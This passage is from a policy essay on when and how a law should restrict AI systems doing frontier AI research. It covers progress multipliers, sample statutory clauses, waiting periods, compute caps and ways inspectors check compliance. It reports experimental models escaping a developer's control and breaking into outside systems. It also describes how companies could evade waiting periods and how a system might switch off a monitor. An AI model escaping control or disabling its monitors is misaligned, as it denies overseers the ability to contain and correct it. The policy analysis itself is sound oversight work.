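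Another assumption is that the multiplier stays constant after the crossing. The AI Futures Project's values of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November imply that it is doubling about once a year. If the multiplier starts at *m* and doubles every *d* months, the time left is

*d* × log₂(1 + 36 × ln 2 / (*m* × *d*))

The table uses this formula to find the highest multiplier at which AI can cross the line and still leave enough notice.

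| Notice needed | Multiplier stays constant | Multiplier doubles every year | Multiplier doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 months | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A value below 1 means that AI would have had to cross the line before it sped up research at all. The bottom row is plausible, since Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they considered need more than two years of preparation. A government that starts preparing only when AI crosses the line is probably too late.

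The limits in the table depend just as much on the distance to general superiority, which nobody knows. They are proportional to it, so they halve if the remaining work would take people 18 months and double if it would take six years. If it would take 13 years, roughly the wait until Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation, a government that needed six months could wait until the multiplier reached 26.

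Some of the remaining work may not speed up at all. If 12 of the 36 months are spent waiting for real-world results, such as whether children have retained a lesson, a multiplier of 10 leaves 12 + 24 ÷ 10 = 14.4 months, and no multiplier can bring the total below 12. But this margin protects people only if a system is harmless until it has closed its last gap, which is not a safe assumption.

### From a multiplier to a share of the work

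Paragraph (1)(b) depends on a share of the work, so the drafter has to convert the multiplier into a share. Cotra offers a rough method. Capabilities improve through extra compute and better software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total pace to double. Her simple model treats labour and compute for experiments as equally important, so the uplift to labour must be the square of the software speed-up, or about six to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the uplift needed today at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

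The next table applies her method in reverse, without the adjustment for easy ideas. The shares come from the earlier formula, 1 − 1/*u*, and general superiority is again 36 months away at human pace.

| AI's share of the work | Uplift | Progress multiplier | Months left if the multiplier stays constant | Months left if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2–1.3 | 28–30 | 17 |
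| 75% | 4 | 1.5–1.7 | 22–24 | 14–15 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.1–2.4 | 15–17 | 11–12 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.7–3.3 | 11–13 | 8–10 |
| 99% | 100 | 5.5–7.0 | 5–7 | 5–6 |

Raising the limit from 90% to 99% cuts the lead time by half or more. A regulator would also struggle to tell shares in the nineties apart. If it misjudged a tenfold uplift by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, it would report a share anywhere from 85% to 93%.

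The conversion depends on Cotra's assumption that extra labour can partly make up for scarce chips. In the earlier example of a project with 69 days of waiting in every 100, automating all the staff work would raise the multiplier to only 1.45. The remaining three years would then take about 25 months, and even a line set very high on the scale would leave plenty of time. The evidence on bottlenecks is too weak for anyone to be sure of this, and a drafter who could be sure would hardly need a research trigger.

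### Setting the line too low or too high

Clymer and colleagues propose one of the lower thresholds, which a laboratory crosses when giving up its AI agents would reduce its output more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, that happens at an uplift of 2, when AI does half the work. By its staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift, Anthropic had passed this threshold by March 2026. Clymer and colleagues did not intend their thresholds to trigger action. A ban that began at this one would immediately stop ordinary work at the leading company.

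Needless delay means lost lives as well as lost profits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Karnofsky argues that the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delayed benefits. His proposed tripwires therefore cover only threats with, for example, a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage. He includes AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A ban that began too early could also lose public support, and legislators who repealed it might be slow to pass another.

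A legislature can raise a line that it set too low, but if it sets the line too high, the system the ban was meant to prevent may already exist when the ban begins. The top lines in all three companies' policies carry this risk, since by the time AI could replace a developer's whole research staff, that system could be a few months away or less. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to make models safer.

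The drafter also has to allow for measurement error. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). If the pace doubles every year, it takes almost 11 months to rise from 1.5 to 2.8, so a regulator could be wrong by most of a year about when a company crossed a line.

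This supports a line at about 75%. If the multiplier doubles every year, that line leaves 14 or 15 months before general superiority, enough for the ten months' notice and four or five months for error. A line at 90% leaves only one or two months for error. If general superiority is 18 months away at human pace instead of 36, a 75% line leaves eight or nine months, which is less than the notice needed.

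Anthropic has probably crossed a 75% line. A twelvefold uplift would put AI's share at 92%, or at 88% if the staff overestimate as badly as the programmers in METR's trial did. It is less clear whether other companies have crossed it. Legislators who choose 75% should therefore expect the ban to apply to at least one company immediately, and should tell the public so. Those who find that unacceptable can choose 90%, but Anthropic may have crossed that line too, and it would leave almost no margin for error.

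One feature of Anthropic's policy is worth copying. The company counts a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, so it need not wait for results that arrive months after the research behind them. A legal version would need access to the forecasts, which Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment. With the blanks filled in, paragraph (1) could apply from the first day on which:

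> (a) an AI system that the person possesses can, with the tools and compute available to the person, perform at least as well as skilled researchers at reproducing results, writing and repairing research code, optimising towards a fixed goal, and proposing experiments; or
>
> (b) AI systems do at least 75% of the frontier AI research that the person conducts, commissions or hosts, or the person expects them to do so within six months.

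Part (a) lists abilities instead of giving a percentage, and it leaves out choosing research directions because a ban should not wait until models have research taste. The best models may already meet (a), depending on whether "propose experiments" includes inventing new methods, which models still do badly, or only choosing well among known ones. The narrower reading fits the purpose better, because choosing well among known methods is enough to speed up most incremental research. A company could try to avoid the second half of (b) by making no forecasts, but one that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what it expects, as Anthropic did in November.

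## What the trigger sets off, and how compliance is checked

The sample clause determines when a company comes under the law, but not what the company must then do. From strictest to mildest, a legislature could impose:

- A halt: the company stops developing more capable models.
- A ban on automated research: people may continue the work, but may not have AI do it for them.
- A licence: AI may do the research once a regulator has approved the safeguards.
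- A cap on compute: AI may do the research, but only with a limited amount of computing power.
- A waiting period: the company must wait before it uses each new model for research.

### Halts, bans on automation and licences

A halt gives the most protection, because a company that trains no model better than its current ones is unlikely to produce superintelligence. It is also the easiest rule to check, since training a frontier model occupies many chips for weeks or months. California may soon debate a temporary halt. On 7 December 2026 state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote a bill to pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to the San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving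 AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The bill's definition of recursive self-improvement would determine whether it stops a laboratory whose staff still choose the research directions.

A halt on training would not stop all progress. A company could still improve its system's research ability by organising its agents better, as TrainExplorer did. The world's stock of chips would also keep growing. If it continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 11 times as large after a two-year halt, and developers could quickly make up much of the lost time. A legislature could reduce that risk by lifting the halt in stages.

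A ban on automated research does less damage to the company, which can keep selling its models and having its staff improve them. A stricter ban gains more time. In the earlier example, general superiority was 36 months away at human pace, and a company that crossed the 75% line would reach it in 14 or 15 months if automation kept spreading. Forbidding all use of AI in frontier research would restore nearly the full 36 months, but it would also outlaw code completion. If the law only required the company to keep AI's share just under 75%, the progress multiplier would stop rising, which would leave about 22 to 24 months. In either case, people could still build superintelligence themselves, so the law would also have to prohibit building it outright.

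A licence lets automated research continue only at companies that meet certain conditions, such as strong security or resident inspectors. Representative Khanna's planned act and the "controlled" category in MIRI's draft treaty would both work in much this way. But there is no agreed test of whether a company can control a system more capable than any it has built. Without one, a regulator might never issue a licence if it insisted on proof, and it would stop nobody if it accepted good intentions instead.

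A licence is attractive mainly because the restriction ends when someone has met a condition, not on a fixed date. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for a limit of this kind in an open letter of 14 September. He urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026). Ten days later, during the UN General Assembly, three civil society groups made a similar appeal (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). Türk's letter is not binding, but it shows that the demand for limits on automated research has spread beyond AI safety campaigners.

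### California's cap on compute

The most detailed proposal for a cap is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as McNerney's bill. It would limit the share of computing power a developer may use for recursive self-improvement, and make the developer wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. According to Focal News, Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but didn't name them.

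Press accounts differ on when the limits would begin. Focal News describes them as duties that companies would have without any trigger. The San Francisco Focal describes them as powers that the emergency office could use after finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. The office could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or make developers use a set share of their compute to reduce risks. If the second account is right, the bill's trigger is based on results and would probably apply late.

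The quarterly reviews matter because a fixed share of a growing stock of chips also grows. Suppose a company has a million chips and the cap is 20%, so it can use 200,000 for automated research. If its stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, the same 20% is 660,000 chips. To hold the number at 200,000, the office would have to lower the cap to about 15%, 11%, 8% and then 6% over four quarters. If better software also triples the work each chip can do that year, the cap would have to fall to about 2% to hold the amount of research steady.

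A share also favours the biggest company, since a laboratory with five times as many chips may do five times as much automated research. A fixed number of chips per company would avoid that. But even this might not prevent an intelligence explosion, because progress on a fixed number of chips can still accelerate if the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. A cap slows the feedback, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

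Identifying the five fastest companies is also difficult because it requires a measure of pace, and the existing measures give different results. The sixth-fastest company could automate freely until it overtook one of the five, and the fifth would have a reason to look slower than it was. A rule like the sample clause, which applies to any developer that crosses the threshold, avoids both problems.

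### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts a company only when it has a new model. Amodei proposed one in his November essay to separate ordinary uses of AI inside companies from a process in which models build their successors without human involvement. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it calls an experiment and may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

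Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days. If all progress towards the next model stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the interval by 12%, to 134 days, and a 90-day wait by 75%, to 210 days. These are upper limits, because the staff, the chips and the previous model all remain available during the wait.

A more realistic estimate depends on how much better the new model is at research. If research runs *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days costs

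*W* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days. The AI Futures Project's progress multipliers of 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November imply that *g* is about 1.25 for models 120 days apart. In a 90-day wait, the company would then get through work that would have taken 72 days with the new model, so it would lose only 18 days.

| Wait | Added to a 120-day interval if all progress stops | Added if the previous model carries on | Most times a year that a new model can help build the next |
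|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 2% | 26 |
| 60 days | 50% | 10% | 6 |
| 90 days | 75% | 15% | 4 |

A waiting period could matter more later than it does now, as the last column shows. If AI could build a better model in ten days, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to about four rounds a year, whereas a 14-day wait would allow about 15.

At the present pace, the time gained is modest. A 90-day wait would add two to 11 months to the 14 or 15 months left after a company crosses the 75% threshold. A 14-day wait would add ten days to two months.

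The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system that Anthropic cannot stop, six 14-day waits would delay that system by 84 days. This generously assumes no progress during the waits. If the previous model kept working, the total delay would be about 17 days. Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. The comparison is fair, since the figures in the table correspond to slowing from 90 km/h to between 80 and 88.

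His objection is harder to apply to a 90-day wait that a regulator can extend, but it does expose a weakness of any fixed period, which may end before anyone has made the next model safe. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He argues that they could now use the time well. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The fixes are useful, but they don't show that the company could control a much more capable system.

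Developers could also exploit the wording of a waiting period. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins after training ends, so a company with the same rule could use an almost finished version beforehand. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer could release a series of small improvements internally and never have to wait. A regulator should therefore apply the wait to unfinished versions and compare each model with the last one that completed its wait. It also has to decide what counts as capabilities research, because some work, such as finding a better way to grade a model's answers, can make the model both safer and more capable.

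### Rules that apply before release

A company can use a model for research as soon as the model works, and it never has to sell it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, starts using it to develop its successor the next day, and plans to release it on 1 June. A law that requires tests before release would allow three months of automated research first. If the developer produces a new model every 120 days, that is three-quarters of the time between models.

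On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published the clearest recent call for government action, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory "pre-deployment testing" and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Unless "deployment" includes use by a developer's own staff and agents, the tests would come too late to affect automated research.

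Some AI models have already proved dangerous before release. According to Bonta, experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control during testing in the summer of 2026 and broke into other systems, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. In November Bonta sued the company, alleging, among other things, that it failed to promptly disclose what had happened.

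Some proposals cover the earlier stages. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The shutdown power would help after a model had escaped, but it is less suited to automated research that is going as the company planned, because nobody would see an emergency.

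A law has to name several separate stages, because one that mentioned only release would cover just one of the four steps Anthropic has taken. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, which restricts customers but not its own researchers. It also delayed full internal use of one model, postponed training the next, and adopted the 14-day wait.

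The sample clause could combine a ban on automated research, a licence and a waiting period:

> (8) While this Part applies to a person, the person must not, without a licence:
>
> (a) use a system described in paragraph (1)(a) for frontier AI research; or
>
> (b) have AI systems do 75% or more of the person's frontier AI research.
>
> (9) "Use" includes use by the person's staff, contractors and AI systems, whether or not the person has released the system.
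>
> (10) A licence must forbid the person to use a more capable frontier model, including an unfinished one, for frontier AI research until:
>
> (a) at least 90 days have passed since the model's training ended; and
>
> (b) the regulator has found the person's safeguards adequate.

Under paragraph (8), the company could still sell its best system to customers, and its engineers could use weaker models for code completion. Paragraph (10) makes 90 days a minimum, so a company that wasn't ready would have to wait longer. Legislators who wanted a halt could replace all three paragraphs with a ban on training any model more capable than the company's current best, which would be simpler to enforce, though much harder to pass.

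### What each kind of check would miss

Suppose a company is 30 days into a 90-day wait, and one of its teams has been asking the new model which experiments to run next, then having an older model write the code. This is a serious breach, because choosing experiments is the part of research where a better model may help most. An inspector has four main ways to detect it.

The first way to check compliance is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can examine training methods as well as finished models and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators. The White House accord of September 2026 recommends similar steps across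 the industry, but it is voluntary.

An evaluator who attends the team's meetings and can search the model's session logs has a good chance of catching the breach. The chance is much lower if the team works for a contractor in another city, or if the company runs thousands of agents and the evaluators read only a small sample of their logs. Even evaluators who see everything can misunderstand it, particularly if AI produced the work and the company's own staff don't fully understand it.

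In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, and that those who earn the same will depend on people with a stake in the company. He predicts something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its fraud. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check.

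METR did publicly question Anthropic's conclusion in August that it was still below its research threshold. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see, which supports Gyges's point about authority. A government could fix much of this by hiring the evaluators itself, charging the companies for their work, and barring the evaluators from jobs at those companies for a few years afterwards. Ten evaluators at each of five laboratories, earning $400,000 a year each, would cost $20 million a year in pay.

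Compute records are harder to fake than friendliness in a meeting. They can show how many chips a company has, which model ran on them and for how long. They are the best evidence of whether a company is doing a forbidden training run or using a large group of agents to work on experiments. In this case they would probably show nothing unusual, because a few conversations about research plans use almost no computing power. They also don't show why a model was running, since answering a customer and advising a researcher leave much the same record. Chips that the company rents abroad under another firm's name may not appear in the records.

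The California bill relies on monthly reports. The leading developers would publish how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. An auditor can compare the totals with electricity bills and records from the software that assigns jobs to chips. But the company chooses how to label each project, and a lot of work belongs in both categories. Monthly reports might also help to punish a breach but come too late to prevent it. If a company broke a 14-day wait on the first day of the month, the waiting period would end before its report was due.

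The members of the team know exactly what they did, and protecting staff who report breaches might be the only way to find out. The law should override any secrecy agreement, cover contractors as well as employees, and let both report directly to the regulator. Some staff are willing to speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others may keep quiet because they own shares, trust their managers, or don't realise that asking a model a few questions broke the law. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

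Each method covers part of what another misses. Evaluators can use an employee's tip to decide which logs to read, and use the compute records to check whether those logs are complete. The regulator would still miss some small breaches, but it would have a much better chance of detecting large ones, which require many chips or many people and shorten the lead time most.

### Rivalry between companies

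AI companies say they would slow down more if their competitors did. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't specify when anyone should use those tools.

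In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI might both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead and alone adopts a 90-day wait could lose its whole lead in one generation. If its previous model kept working during the wait, it would lose the lead in about five generations.

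That helps to explain why Anthropic recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14 for itself. Häggström replies that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way. The company's removal of its 2023 commitment to pause gives this view some support. Both criticisms support the case for a law, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when its share price falls, and its competitors have the same duty.

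A law also removes a legal obstacle to coordination between companies. Amodei notes that some forms are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

Limits would have drawbacks. Investment in AI could account for as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, according to a projection Martin cites, and he expects any decision that hurt the leading companies commercially to affect the whole economy. Patients would also lose out if medicine needs better models. In the example above, a 90-day wait would delay the benefits of general superiority by between two and 11 months. Paragraph (8) leaves existing models on sale, so hospitals and laboratories could keep using them for medical research, but they would have to wait for anything that only later models can do.

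### China and an international limit

A law that binds only American companies could let China take the lead in AI. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for opposing a complete pause, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would instead slow development somewhat, keep the export controls on advanced chips, and seek a safety agreement with China.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly a slowdown would use up a lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep their present pace. A 90-day wait that stopped all progress would set the American companies back 90 days per generation, and their lead would be gone after two generations, or about 14 months. If the wait set them back only 18 days, the lead would last ten generations, or almost four years. Chinese developers also learn from American models and published methods, so they would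 probably slow down a little as well. A country could therefore keep its lead for some time with a waiting period, but not if it alone halted for long.

Ilya Sutskever, the head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote alongside the employees' statement that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The 22 leaders and ministers who signed the September call want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A research trigger could be one of those thresholds. However, the United States and China, which produce most of the world's frontier models, were not among the original signatories.

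An agreement with China would also have to rely on different checks. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors sit in on research meetings or read session logs, and staff who reported a breach to a foreign regulator could face prison. Inspecting chips is more promising, because data centres are large and use a lot of power. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that would let each side confirm how the other is using its chips, so that a future agreement could include both countries. Until that technology works, China and the United States could probably check a limit on very large training runs. A 90-day wait would be much harder to check, because a few people could break it by using an idle model, without switching on another data centre.

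## Comparing the two triggers on the same systems

A legislature that adopts a research trigger still has to decide what to do with the breadth trigger in most proposed bans. It could drop the breadth trigger, let either trigger start the ban, or require a system to meet both.

The research trigger compared here is the one in the sample clause. It applies when a system matches skilled researchers at four kinds of AI research, or when AI does at least 75% of a developer's frontier research. For the breadth trigger, take the regulator's tests in 20 fields from the 17-of-20 example, and suppose the ban begins when a system matches or exceeds skilled people in 15 of them. Now consider five systems:

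- The specialist: an expert AI researcher that passes in eight technical fields but is poor at law, persuasion and ten others.
- The generalist: an expert in all the fields except AI research.
- The fleet: thousands of copies of a model that passes in ten fields. They do most of a laboratory's research while people choose the directions.
- The design tool: a narrow system that only designs faster chips or faster training code.
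- The biology system: an expert in biology with no skill in AI research.

The Sanders and Casar bill aims to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office. Given that aim, a trigger should cover systems that could escape control, or would soon lead to one that could, and leave other systems alone.

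| System | Research trigger | Breadth trigger | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Applies at once | Applies about ten months later | The research trigger is right if research is fast |
| Generalist | Doesn't apply | Applies at once | The breadth trigger is right |
| Fleet | Applies when AI's share reaches 75% | Applies when the model passes in five more fields | Doubtful, because it depends on bottlenecks |
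| Design tool | Doesn't apply, but the tool's work can count towards the 75% | Doesn't apply | Usually right, but doubtful if the tool speeds progress a lot |
| Biology system | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Right, if another law covers weapons |

### The specialist and the generalist

The specialist is probably not dangerous by itself, since it would have little ability to persuade people. The case for stopping it is that it would help build superintelligence.

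Suppose people working at their usual pace would need 36 months to close the specialist's 12 gaps, or three months per gap. If the specialist does 75% of the research and the progress multiplier doubles every year, all 12 gaps close in 14 or 15 months. The first seven close in about ten months, bringing the system up to 15 fields. A breadth trigger set at 15 fields would leave less than five months before general superiority. If the ban began at 11 fields, a bare majority, it would leave nine or ten months.

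In practice the easy gaps would close before the slow ones, so the breadth trigger might leave more time than this. The research trigger's advantage also depends on how uneven the system's abilities are. If the specialist were poor only at law and persuasion, it would pass in 18 fields, so the breadth trigger would already apply.

Some breadth definitions would cover the specialist sooner because they include systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the required range. Such modifications get easier as AI gets better at research. A prosecutor could argue that a system able to teach itself law in three weeks already meets the definition, though the court would have to predict the result of training that nobody had done.

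The research trigger would miss a generalist system that outperforms people at persuasion, hacking, finance and military planning but cannot automate AI research. Such a system might escape human control without ever improving itself, yet under a research trigger alone its developer could legally run a million copies.

A generalist that is bad at AI research may never exist. Karnofsky expects skill at AI research to arrive before skill at research in general, partly because developers are especially likely to train for it. AI research also relies heavily on programming and mathematics, so a system expert at both would have to be trained in an unusual way to be bad at it. But Erdil and Barnett argue that broad automation will come before full research automation, which makes something like this generalist more plausible.

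A law that banned only AI research ability could also make the generalist more likely. A developer could respond by removing AI papers from the training data and training the model to refuse research tasks. The public would gain something if the model really couldn't help build its successor, but the developer would still have a system that outperformed people at almost everything else.

### The fleet, the design tool and the biology system

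The research trigger applies to the fleet once the regulator's sample puts AI's share at 75%. Whether this is the right result depends on the bottlenecks in Jones's model, which the share does not measure. If the bottlenecks are weak, general superiority could be little more than a year away. If experiments are delayed mostly by a shortage of chips, research may run only about 1.3 times as fast, and a ban would stop a laboratory that was not much faster than before. The people choosing the research directions could also refuse to pursue superintelligence, but this cannot be relied on if they want to build it.

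The fleet raises a problem for the breadth trigger too, because the regulator has to decide what counts as one system. Suppose a company trains 20 models, each expert in one field, and has them work together. The ban never applies if the regulator tests the models separately, because each passes in only one field, but as a team they pass in all 20. A breadth trigger therefore needs a rule that treats connected neural networks and the software around them as one AI system. *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human for preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses this rule when it limits how fast AI may run.

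The design tool does only one of the four kinds of research in the ability test, so it does not trigger the ban by itself. Its work for a frontier developer counts towards the 75%, but the sample clause does not cover a chip company that neither trains nor holds a frontier model. This is usually the right result, because a tool that cuts training time by 1% does not threaten anyone's control.

A much better tool could pose an indirect threat. If every year it tripled the work that chips could do, AI progress might speed up greatly while people still did most of a laboratory's research. Paragraph (5) of the sample clause would not help, because the developer could truthfully name faster chips as another cause. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire would cover this case, because it applies if AI can do the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if AI "by any mechanism" dramatically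 accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024. But the second test has the usual weaknesses of a rule based on results.

Neither trigger applies to the biology system, which is right on the control argument because the system can't build a successor or run a government. It could still help someone kill millions of people, and those who want a ban mainly to prevent extinction may object to leaving it out. Karnofsky deals with this danger through two separate tripwires. One covers AI that could guide a college-educated person without relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The other covers AI that would raise a moderately funded state weapons programme to the level of a top team in 2023. Karnofsky suggests safeguards to prevent users from getting dangerous help from the model and to prevent anyone from stealing it, whereas a ban on automated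 AI research would leave an existing biology system untouched.

The Sanders and Casar bill lists both skill at AI research and skill at designing pathogens as precursors. According to Reason, it defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. This describes skill at AI research well, but skill at designing pathogens much less so. A system specialized in AI research could help build a biology system, but not the other way around. A clearer law would give weapons their own section and safeguards.

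### A ban that needs only one condition

Under an "either" rule, the ban would begin when a system met the research condition or the breadth condition. It would cover the specialist and the generalist immediately, and the fleet when its share reached 75%.

The best argument for letting either condition start the ban is that nobody knows which ability will arrive first. If Karnofsky is right, the research condition will start it, and if Erdil and Barnett are right, the breadth condition will. Waiting to find out could be an irreversible mistake. Aguirre argues that a developer that has spent heavily on building a system will face enormous pressure to use it, and that others will be tempted to leak or steal it.

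A rule that covers any system meeting either condition misses fewer dangerous systems than one condition alone, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose each condition misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly covers 20% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the either-condition rule misses only 4% of the dangerous systems (0.2 × 0.2) but covers 36% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). A rule requiring both conditions misses 36% of the dangerous systems and covers 4% of the harmless ones. Real errors would overlap, since a tester who underestimates a model's research ability will probably underestimate its other abilities, so the either-condition rule would miss more than 4%.

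False alarms increase as the legislature adds conditions. The Sanders and Casar bill covers any system that meets either of the two alternatives in its definition or any one of six precursors. Eight independent conditions that each wrongly covered only 5% of harmless systems would together cover about a third of them. One loose condition can cause more false alarms than that, as the research precursor would if Schlangen is right that today's models already meet it.

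A rule that applies when either trigger is met therefore depends on the assumption that society can tolerate stopping some systems that would have been harmless. That assumption is easier to accept for a temporary limit on a few companies than for a permanent ban with prison sentences.

### A ban that needs both conditions

Under a "both" rule, the ban begins when the later condition is met, so it can never begin earlier than it would under a breadth trigger alone. The specialist meets the research condition today and the breadth condition in ten months. The ban therefore begins in ten months, as it would under a breadth trigger, and the research condition provides no early warning. The research condition will also sometimes delay the ban, because it exempts the generalist for as long as that system remains bad at AI research.

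Its great advantage is precision. A system that is better than people at most things and can also build its successors is the clearest case of what supporters fear, and courts would rarely ban a harmless one by mistake. Aguirre reasons similarly about liability, and would make it strictest for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that lack one of the three, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, could qualify for a safe harbour with ordinary liability. But Aguirre does not rely on this combination alone. He would also cap the compute behind any AI output at 10^27 operations, and thinks it wise to forbid systems that can "autonomously self-improve".

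A ban that takes effect only when a system meets both conditions is safe only if nothing irreversible happens before then and the government can act in the time that remains. In the specialist's case, the government would have less than five months.

The best-known definition of this type is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, "all of the characteristics" on a list of three:

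1. It can work effectively on its own for long periods, towards broad goals in open-ended settings.
2. It can match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks".
3. It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The definition combines broad performance, self-modification and long autonomous work, but self-modification is different from AI research. The generalist might meet the self-modification condition by changing its own settings to switch off a monitor, which takes no research skill. A model that trains a separate successor might not meet it, because the model's own functions stay the same. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" also make the condition easy to satisfy, perhaps for any capable agent that can edit the software it runs on, so in practice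 breadth would probably decide most cases.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not ban any level of ability, so it does not use this definition as a trigger. If a drafter copied the definition into a ban, the trigger would come late. The bill mainly requires developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Anyone who failed to do so, or released such a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan must cover what the tests found about "automated AI development capabilities", so research ability would inform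 a later decision by Congress but would not trigger anything itself.

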